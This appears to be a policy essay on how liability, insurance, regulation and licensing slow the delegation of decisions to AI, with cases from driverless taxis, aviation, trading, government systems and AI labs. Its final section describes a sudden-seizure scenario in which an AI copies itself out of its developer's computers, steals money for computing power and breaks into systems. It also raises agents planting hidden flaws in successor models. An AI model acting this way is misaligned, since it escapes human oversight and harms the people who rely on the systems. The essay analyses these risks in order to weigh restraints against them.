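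Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary, collapsed after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. It later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

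Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, which a company of its size could have paid many times over. The suspension of its permits and the loss of regulators' trust did far more damage, which is a reason to weigh the licence column more heavily than the others.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, expanded over the same period. It began offering the public rides without safety drivers in Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and the company calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places.

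The record is less informative about deaths. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average drivers would be involved in about 1.5 deaths over that distance. With so few expected, chance could easily double the number or reduce it to zero. Faults that all the cars share are another concern. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some of them illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin.

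Waymo's cars no longer need a person to approve each manoeuvre, but they can request help from remote staff when a situation is unclear. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars met dark traffic lights at once and requested confirmation of what to do. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stalled cars blocked streets. The arrangement works well while unclear situations are rare and independent, but a shared problem can produce more requests than staff can handle at once.

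Tesla, by contrast, sells cars whose owners must supervise the software. In the *Benavides* case, the jury made Tesla pay part of the damages after an owner failed to do so. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026.

The restraints slowed this industry down, but passengers in these cities now travel every day with no driver. The restraints removed two companies whose cars had hurt people and rewarded one that could show regulators and insurers a long record of safe driving. This outcome should encourage people who mainly fear careless deployment, but it is less reassuring to those who expect the restraints to keep people in charge.

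### Airliners

Airliners must have two pilots, but they are also highly automated. The autopilot flies most of a typical trip and can land the plane on suitably equipped runways. The pilots choose what it should do, watch it and take over if it fails. The two-pilot rule guarantees that somebody can intervene, but it has never required a person to approve each movement of the controls.

Cockpit crews have also shrunk. Some long-distance airliners of the 1950s carried two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better equipment replaced the last three one by one. American pilots' unions fought to keep the engineer, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets.

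Manufacturers have since explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of this and published the results in 2025. The researchers could not show that, with today's cockpits, such flights would be as safe as current ones. The pilot on duty might fall ill while the other was asleep. A pilot who had just woken might be too groggy to take over, and nobody would be there to notice the first pilot's mistakes. The agency would not relax the rule without evidence of equal safety, so the lack of evidence was enough to keep two pilots at the controls.

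The second pilot is also cheap relative to what she protects. If she costs an airline $200 an hour, that is $1.33 per passenger per hour on a plane with 150 passengers. A taxi driver's wages come out of one or two fares, so a taxi company saves far more per passenger by removing the driver. This probably helps explain why investors spent billions on driverless taxis while airlines still carry two pilots, though regulation and the number of lives at risk matter too.

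### Ordinary decisions inside firms

These requirements give most software work little protection. Programmers need no licence, and a firm can usually restore the previous version if a change goes wrong. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75% in 2026, with human developers then reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

That review still has value. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026), three Google employees describe letting an agent work unattended for 11 hours to find ways to speed up a large program with nearly 17,000 automated tests. The team accepted two of the agent's improvements, which cut one delay by about 40% and another by 21%, and rejected four. Google had no legal duty to check the improvements, but did so because the agent's judgment was not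 yet good enough, even on a task with so many tests. But where reviewers are scarce, firms can cut the review, as the software company that doubled its output did.

Sellers can delegate much of their pricing to software when a mistake costs little. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used programs that each set the price of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, based on the other's price. One program slightly undercut its rival, and the other charged about 27% more. The price climbed past $23 million before somebody noticed. Nobody had bought the book at that price, and the sellers could correct the error in a minute.

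A smaller error may do more harm because people don't notice it. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used competitors' private data to keep rents high. According to the complaint, RealPage encouraged landlords to switch on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. In 2025 the company agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of such data. A tenant overcharged $30 a month could hardly have discovered it alone, so the restriction depended on a government department with the staff to investigate.

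Automated management decisions are hard to challenge, as hiring decisions were in Derek Mobley's case. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after its software flagged them for possible fraud. Uber said that employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court found little evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic. It treated most of the dismissals as automated, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation under European data protection law. Most American workers have no comparable right.

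### Trading

In trading, the risk of losses has not kept people in charge of most orders. Trading firms bear their own losses, which can appear within seconds, yet software places most orders on large stock exchanges without anyone approving them. If a person took even two seconds to check an order, the price would often no longer be available, and the firm would miss the trade while still paying the reviewer's wages.

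Firms and regulators have relied on automatic limits instead, and have usually tightened them after an accident. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall. They did not halt trading in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, because the first circuit breaker was set at a 10% fall and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%. Much of that fall happened within minutes, and the index then recovered most of the loss. Regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares and required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange.

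Two years later, on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes despite these rules. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent orders by mistake. Outside investors had to rescue the firm, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. The loss was about 38 times the fine, so the risk of trading losses already gave Knight a much stronger reason to be careful than the threat of such a fine. The industry improved its controls and continued to trade automatically.

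### Social media feeds

Software decides the order of posts in a social media feed without an employee's approval. It makes billions of these choices a day, and each matters too little to be worth reviewing, so the harm comes from the overall pattern. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and reactions from friends. Its own researchers later warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Managers had chosen the goal, but they learned its effect only after the software had been optimising for it for a long time.

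In the United States, Section 230, a law passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court also rejected a claim that platforms had aided a terrorist attack by recommending the Islamic State's videos. But in 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok after its software recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Such a claim needs a specific victim and a specific video, so it offers little protection against recommendations that affect what a whole population believes.

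The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their systems and to offer a feed that does not use a profile of the user, but it allows software to do the ranking.

### Government and the armed forces

Public agencies make decisions about people who cannot choose a different agency, and the law often protects the agencies from paying for mistakes. American governments are generally immune from lawsuits unless they have consented to them. The federal government has consented by statute to many negligence claims, but it remains immune from claims over decisions that involve policy judgment, which could include a decision to automate a programme.

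In 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. For about two years, the system issued fraud findings automatically, and the state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of these findings, it reversed 93%. The victims were identifiable, and many lost wages or tax refunds, but they had to go to the state's supreme court to win the right to claim damages. Michigan did not agree to a settlement, of $20 million, until 2022.

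Australia's "Robodebt" scheme worked in much the same way. It estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual tax records, then told them to repay any benefits above what that estimate allowed. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Courts could eventually stop the scheme and compensate the victims, but only after it had run for more than four years. The officials who saved money by removing caseworkers did not personally pay for the errors.

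The armed forces are even better protected from liability. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, using an advanced combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the system. A federal appeal court dismissed the case, partly because the law preserves the government's immunity for combat. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Victims who cannot win damages in court for a human error in combat will also struggle to win them for a software error.

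Commanders still have reasons for caution, since an unreliable weapon can kill their own soldiers. A US Defense Department directive also requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target, and the department can revise it. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards drones that steer themselves for the last part of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target. Pilots still choose the targets for now, but jamming earlier in the flight gives designers a reason to let the software choose.

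### Inside AI companies

Engineers at an AI company need no licence to delegate research to an agent, and the research puts no patient or passenger directly at risk. The company bears the loss if an agent wastes a week of computing power, but if the agent introduces a hidden flaw into the next model, the loss may fall on customers and strangers much later, and nobody may be able to trace the cause. Liability and insurance therefore only weakly discourage this delegation, although it could affect every sector that uses the resulting model.

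The competitive benefit is large. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

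The companies set the main limits themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believes Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A company that reaches such a threshold can take the precautions it promised or revise the policy without a regulator's agreement.

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to the company's September report. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Researchers already have little time to check the agents' work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for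 every human research day*, notes that this ratio measures running time, not useful results. By October the ratio was 5.7. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking agents would have 39 minutes for each agent workday at the lower ratio and 21 minutes at the higher one. Computing costs do little to limit the use of agents, since some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day, Udinmwen reports.

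#### What Google's 88% measures

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remained involved as AI automated some parts.

The 88% figure could reflect a rule or the agents' present limits. As the models improve, it should stay high if Google requires human involvement for safety, but fall if people step in because the agents get stuck or misunderstand the goal. The second explanation fits the other evidence better. No outside law sets the number, Google's engineers rejected four of the six improvements from the overnight run, and OpenAI's agents finish a growing share of tasks without help. "Steer" may also include telling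 an agent what to build, so a change could count towards the 88% even if an agent did nearly all the work.

Google has a policy of keeping people involved. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said it would never fully drop human oversight. Google could keep that promise with a figure much lower than 88%, because people could oversee the choice of experiments and the release of models without touching most code. In the same interview, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) also reports. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless AI sped up important parts of the work without yet speeding up the whole. Either way, the 88% is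 best read as a measure of reliability in the autumn of 2026, supported by a company policy that Google could change.

### How much firms let agents do alone

Official surveys record which industries use AI but seldom record whether a person approves its decisions. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was above 60% in information and communication and far lower in construction. Such counts can overstate how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

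In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, three quarters of financial firms said they used AI. Of their AI uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, and only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates today's agents, but it shows that a regulated industry can adopt AI widely while leaving few decisions entirely to it.

AI companies can see what their customers' agents do, but not always who checks the results. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed actions that agents took through its programming interface, which businesses use to build its models into their own software. Software engineering accounted for about half of the actions, while medicine, finance and law each accounted for a few per cent or less. Some form of human involvement appeared in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such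 as sending an email to a customer. As expected from the table, the sectors where restraints are weakest and mistakes are easiest to correct had adopted agents first.

The study also found that people loosened their control as they gained experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in. These figures come from the months up to early 2026, and the agents have improved considerably since then.

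### How well the scores predict practice

The table is mostly right about the extremes. Airlines and radiology departments keep a qualified person responsible, while social media companies and online sellers let software decide and review the results afterward. Financial firms also partly fit, since the British survey found few fully autonomous uses of AI in an industry where firms and managers answer to a regulator.

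Driverless taxis are the clearest exception, since they score 9 but no longer have a driver. A high score seems to predict that a company will need strong evidence before it can delegate, but may then delegate completely. The table also leaves out wages, which matter because a firm has much more reason to gather that evidence when the person it wants to replace accounts for a large part of the price.

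Trading is more automated than its score of 6 suggests because human review is too slow to be useful there. The armed forces also score 6, and people still make most of their decisions to use force, but that could change if human review becomes too slow there too. Directives, military discipline and doubts about the weapons now restrain the armed forces, and a faster enemy would make all three harder to maintain.

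Software and AI development involve people more than their scores of 3 and 2 would suggest. People still steer most of the work at Google and step in often at OpenAI. AI's unreliability explains this better than any of the five features. That makes human involvement in these sectors less secure than that of airline pilots, whom an airline could not remove just because the autopilot improved.

The low scores count against the sceptics' second premise, that the drawbacks of delegation are greatest where decisions matter most. The premise holds for decisions that can kill an identifiable person within minutes. But victims and courts have the least influence over how governments treat their citizens, what a population reads, how armies fight and how companies build the next AI systems, and these decisions could gradually shift power away from people. Any restraint on them therefore has to come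 mainly from legislators, the organisations' own rules or the limits of the technology.

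## How the requirements weaken, and when they start to favour AI

Legislators can weaken these restraints by shielding AI companies from lawsuits, exempting them from rules, or stopping states from making their own rules. The restraints can also start to favour AI without any change in the law. Courts expect reasonable care and insurers set premiums according to claims, so both may reward a firm for delegating once an AI system makes fewer costly mistakes than the person it replaces.

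### Liability shields and safe harbours

A liability shield blocks some claims against a defendant even if the defendant caused the harm. A safe harbour does the same, but only for defendants that meet certain conditions.

Illinois legislators considered a broad liability shield in 2026. Under SB 3444, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless developer is negligent, but it is usually reckless only if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it. In the earlier example, a $100 billion firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Under ordinary liability, halving that risk is worth up to $50 million to the firm. Under the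 shield, the precaution would be worth nothing to the firm unless a court might call its absence reckless.

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill that would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has since called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it never favoured the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. In July the state enacted a stricter law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first in the country to make large developers hire an independent auditor every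 year.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers from liability only when a licensed professional uses their system. Doctors, lawyers and engineers would still have to verify the system's output, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). VentureBeat reports that developers would have to publish their evaluation methods and known failures, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

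This shield could slow delegation. A developer would be protected while a doctor made the decision but not if it sold software that decided alone, so it would have a reason to keep the doctor in place. The doctor would carry more of the risk but have no more time to check the software's work. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes that position well.

California's SB 813 lost most of the liability protection it offered AI developers before it became law. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original bill would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A version recorded by Plural Policy required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under that version, the tenant with the leaking boiler would have had to prove a lack of reasonable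 care to win anything from the model's developer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim and does not require anyone to have one. Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January, though the state has until 2028 to decide who qualifies as an approved auditor.

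The Trump administration opposes a general liability shield for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies wanted a "blank check on liability" and should not get one (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the point a week later (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Bracken describes a narrower request from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had asked for a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds more like permission for competitors to coordinate than immunity for damage. Some senators want instead to add criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

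Policymakers keep proposing smaller exemptions. The White House's AI task force has urged agencies to be more lenient with companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could reduce the temptation to hide near misses, which Weil's scheme creates, but it also reduces the penalty for having one. The CLARITY Act, a financial bill in the Senate, would create "AI Innovation Labs". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) objects that firms could use these labs to escape financial rules.

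### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most American rules written specifically for AI come from the states. A federal law that overrode them (pre-emption) could remove many restraints at once. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of attempts at pre-emption, none of which produced a statute. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override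 state AI laws.

Proposals in Congress have come to leave more room for state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By late November, Trahan had revised her bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state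 laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes broad pre-emption even less likely.

Even successful pre-emption might leave much of liability law in place. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable law and rules for deployers and users. The tenant could still sue the property company for negligence, because her claim does not depend on a law about AI.

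A state may also weaken its own law under pressure. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024.

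So far, xAI has done worse where states defended their laws. A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Another judge refused to block a California law on disclosing training data (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). xAI has appealed both rulings, but neither case tests whether federal policy overrides state law.

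### Whether competition lowers standards

Governments also compete for AI business. Utah's waivers let start-ups launch AI prescribing systems that most states would not allow, and the European Union postponed its high-risk rules while European companies worried about falling behind. But California and New York, and later Illinois, imposed safety duties on large developers despite the risk that companies would leave. A company cannot escape a rule by moving its head office if the rule applies to everyone who serves the state's residents, and few AI companies would give up customers in California.

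Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to cut safety as an old problem that regulation has solved before. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives examples from American steamboats, meatpacking, mines, garment factories and early aviation. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a company was, so it could save money by taking risks with other people's lives. They write that "the race goes away" once regulation makes companies bear the costs of those risks, for instance through inspections or liability.

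Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety helped companies succeed in the self-driving industry, where cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise and Uber's unit failed. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample for a causal claim, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. Cruise's loss of its permits fits their account, but it also means a regulator, and not just the market, punished the careless firm. They acknowledge that social media turned out differently. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation software, researchers could not agree on what harm the feeds caused, and regulators were slow to act.

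They see no straightforward reason for countries to race either, because accidents from careless adoption mostly hurt the country that allowed it. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and local fears of accidents held the nuclear power industry back.

Critics answer that this assumes regulators keep pace with the technology and countries don't undercut each other. The history of merchant shipping supports part of each position. In nineteenth-century Britain, an owner could overload an old ship, insure it and lose little if it sank with its crew. Samuel Plimsoll, a member of parliament, campaigned for a line on the hull to mark the deepest safe loading. A law of 1876 required the line but let owners choose where to paint it, and Parliament did not close this loophole until 1890. Owners complained that foreign rivals had no such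 limit. In 1906 Britain extended its rule to foreign ships using its ports, and an international convention followed in 1930. Regulation ended much of the race, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it took 54 years to get from the 1876 law to the international convention.

Many owners later registered their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where fees were low and enforcement was often weak. Two tankers flying the Liberian flag, the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 and the *Amoco Cadiz* in 1978, spilled enormous amounts of oil on the coasts of Britain and France, which had not chosen the rules those ships sailed under. In response, European governments set up a joint system in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones.

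That remedy worked because a ship has to enter a port to deliver its cargo. Similarly, a government can inspect a local hospital that uses AI, wherever the developer is based. It has no similar power over a foreign AI company that delegates its own research to agents, even though a flaw introduced in that research could reach the hospital in the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for rules on using AI than for rules on developing it. Rules may also come too late if people adopt AI faster than the law changes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this problem of timing, and call the rate at which people adopt new AI applications a key thing to watch.

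### How the standard of care moves

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Forecasters had broadcast a warning, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, although they were cheap and a forecast could save a barge. The owner argued that it had followed the custom of the trade. Learned Hand, the judge who later wrote the negligence test used for human review, rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

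A patient could make the same argument against a hospital that had never bought a good diagnostic program. That case would be harder to win, because American courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, so a profession that avoided AI would set a standard that did not require it. But courts can overrule a medical standard too. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's supreme court held two eye doctors liable for failing to give a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

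*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use them. At first, a doctor and a machine may do better together because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be wrong. If she is, the patient's lawyer can show the court that the right diagnosis was on her screen. A cautious hospital would then discourage doctors from overruling the machine, or stop paying for their opinions.

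The three authors think this could eventually make medicine worse. New systems would increasingly learn from earlier machines' diagnoses, and doctors would lose the ability to audit them. They propose changing malpractice law to require doctors to keep a meaningful role in diagnosis. Under this proposal, patients would have to accept some extra errors now so that doctors could still catch a bad machine later.

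An experiment suggests that jurors may already favour doctors who agree with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had used no AI, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% if AI had flagged the bleed and fell to 50% if AI had missed it too. Telling people how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist. Real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with each other, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, a radiologist who knew of these results would have a good reason to agree with her software. The need for a responsible person would then keep her involved, but she would do little to check the AI's work.

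### When review adds errors

This pressure is justified only if the machine is better. Microsoft published evidence on this in *Science* in October 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the study, in which generalist physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
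|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases, but a generalist would normally send those cases to a specialist. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, and the gap there is still wide. Because the cases were simulated, nobody had to examine a frightened patient or notice that the patient had left something out. The figures also compare doctors with AI, whereas a hospital deciding whether to keep human review needs to know how often doctors improve the AI's answer after seeing it and how often they make it worse.

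Reviewers correct some of the machine's errors but also change some of its correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose that an error costs $10,000, the deployer bears the whole loss, and reviewers catch half of the machine's errors but introduce errors into 1% of its correct answers.

| Machine's error rate | Errors removed per 10,000 decisions | Errors added | Worth of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 80 | $920 |
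| 5% | 250 | 95 | $155 |
| 2% | 100 | 98 | $2 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | −$49 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | −$95 |

The first row uses MAI-DxO's error rate on the emergency cases. At that rate, a $20 review is easily worth its cost. Below an error rate of about 2%, reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, so a deployer would be better off without review even if it were free. Hand's test would no longer require review, and an injured customer could argue that the review itself was negligent.

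The crossover depends on how reviewers behave. If they changed only one correct answer in 1,000, review would reduce errors until the machine's error rate fell to about 0.2%. Reviewing only doubtful cases also helps. Suppose the machine errs 1% of the time, and the tenth of its decisions that it flags as doubtful contains 80% of its errors. Reviewers who behaved as first assumed would remove 40 errors per 10,000 decisions and add about nine. Averaged over all decisions, this review would be worth about $31 per decision and cost $2. A firm that measured its reviewers carefully would therefore keep some of them for the doubtful cases and delegate the other 90% of its decisions.

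### Insurance claims from driverless cars

Driving provides better evidence than diagnosis, because driverless cars have been on real roads and insurers have counted the claims. In a study published in December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with a baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims against ordinary drivers.

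| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

There were only two injury claims, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the result. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury claims is about 72% to 99%. Liability claims are also useful to insurers because they mostly exclude crashes in which someone else hit the car. However, Waymo co-wrote the study and chooses where its cars drive.

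If an insurer set premiums on these figures, a taxi company would pay far more to insure human drivers than to insure Waymo's software. The company would then have a financial reason to delegate driving to the software, even if no insurer relaxed its terms. But an insurer that based premiums only on past claims would encourage delegation without accounting for the risk of a correlated failure, which could ruin the insurer.

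### Early penalties for relying on people

A few institutions have already favoured AI, mostly in small ways. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), a Canadian judge reduced the legal costs that the winning side could recover, remarking that AI would have shortened its lawyers' preparation. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile when the car's driver-assistance software was on as when they drove themselves. Drivers must still supervise the software.

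Regulators have sometimes gone further and required a machine to act. Since July 2024, the European Union has required automatic emergency braking in every new car sold there, which can stop the car without the driver's approval. The law requires that one narrow decision be delegated to the car and leaves the driver responsible for the rest.

Under international rules, pilots must now follow their collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. The airliner's system had signalled its pilots to climb, but they obeyed a controller who told them to descend. The system follows fixed rules and has a single job, so engineers could test it much more thoroughly than anyone can yet test a general-purpose AI agent.

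## Whether slower delegation would keep humans in control

The sceptics conclude that slow delegation keeps people in control long enough to notice mistakes and correct them. Even if the earlier steps of their argument hold, and hospitals, airlines and banks hand over decisions only after years of evidence, people could still lose control in two different ways. The restraints on delegation work much better against one than the other.

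### Sudden seizure and gradual handover

In a sudden seizure, an AI system takes power that nobody gave it. It might copy itself out of its developer's computers, steal money to rent more computing power, and break into whatever else it needs. This could happen even if no hospital or bank had delegated anything to AI. In a gradual handover, people give the power away, and every step needs somebody's consent, as when a manager drops a review, a ministry buys a system, or a legislature changes a rule. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about gradual handover because most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with misuse or sudden seizure.

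Gradual and sudden loss of control can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. An AI system that already ran a country's payments, for example, would have less left to seize in a sudden takeover.

| Restraint | Effect on gradual handover | Effect on sudden seizure |
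|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Firms keep people in place until errors are rare | An attempt may fail or show itself early |
| Liability | Each handover costs the deployer more | The developer takes more care beforehand, but only up to what it could pay |
| Insurance terms | Can make unreviewed decisions expensive | Little, since insurers avoid losses on this scale |
| Regulatory approval | Can forbid a handover outright | Helps if a regulator tests the model before release |
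| Responsible person | Somebody can refuse | Helps only if the system needs that person to act |

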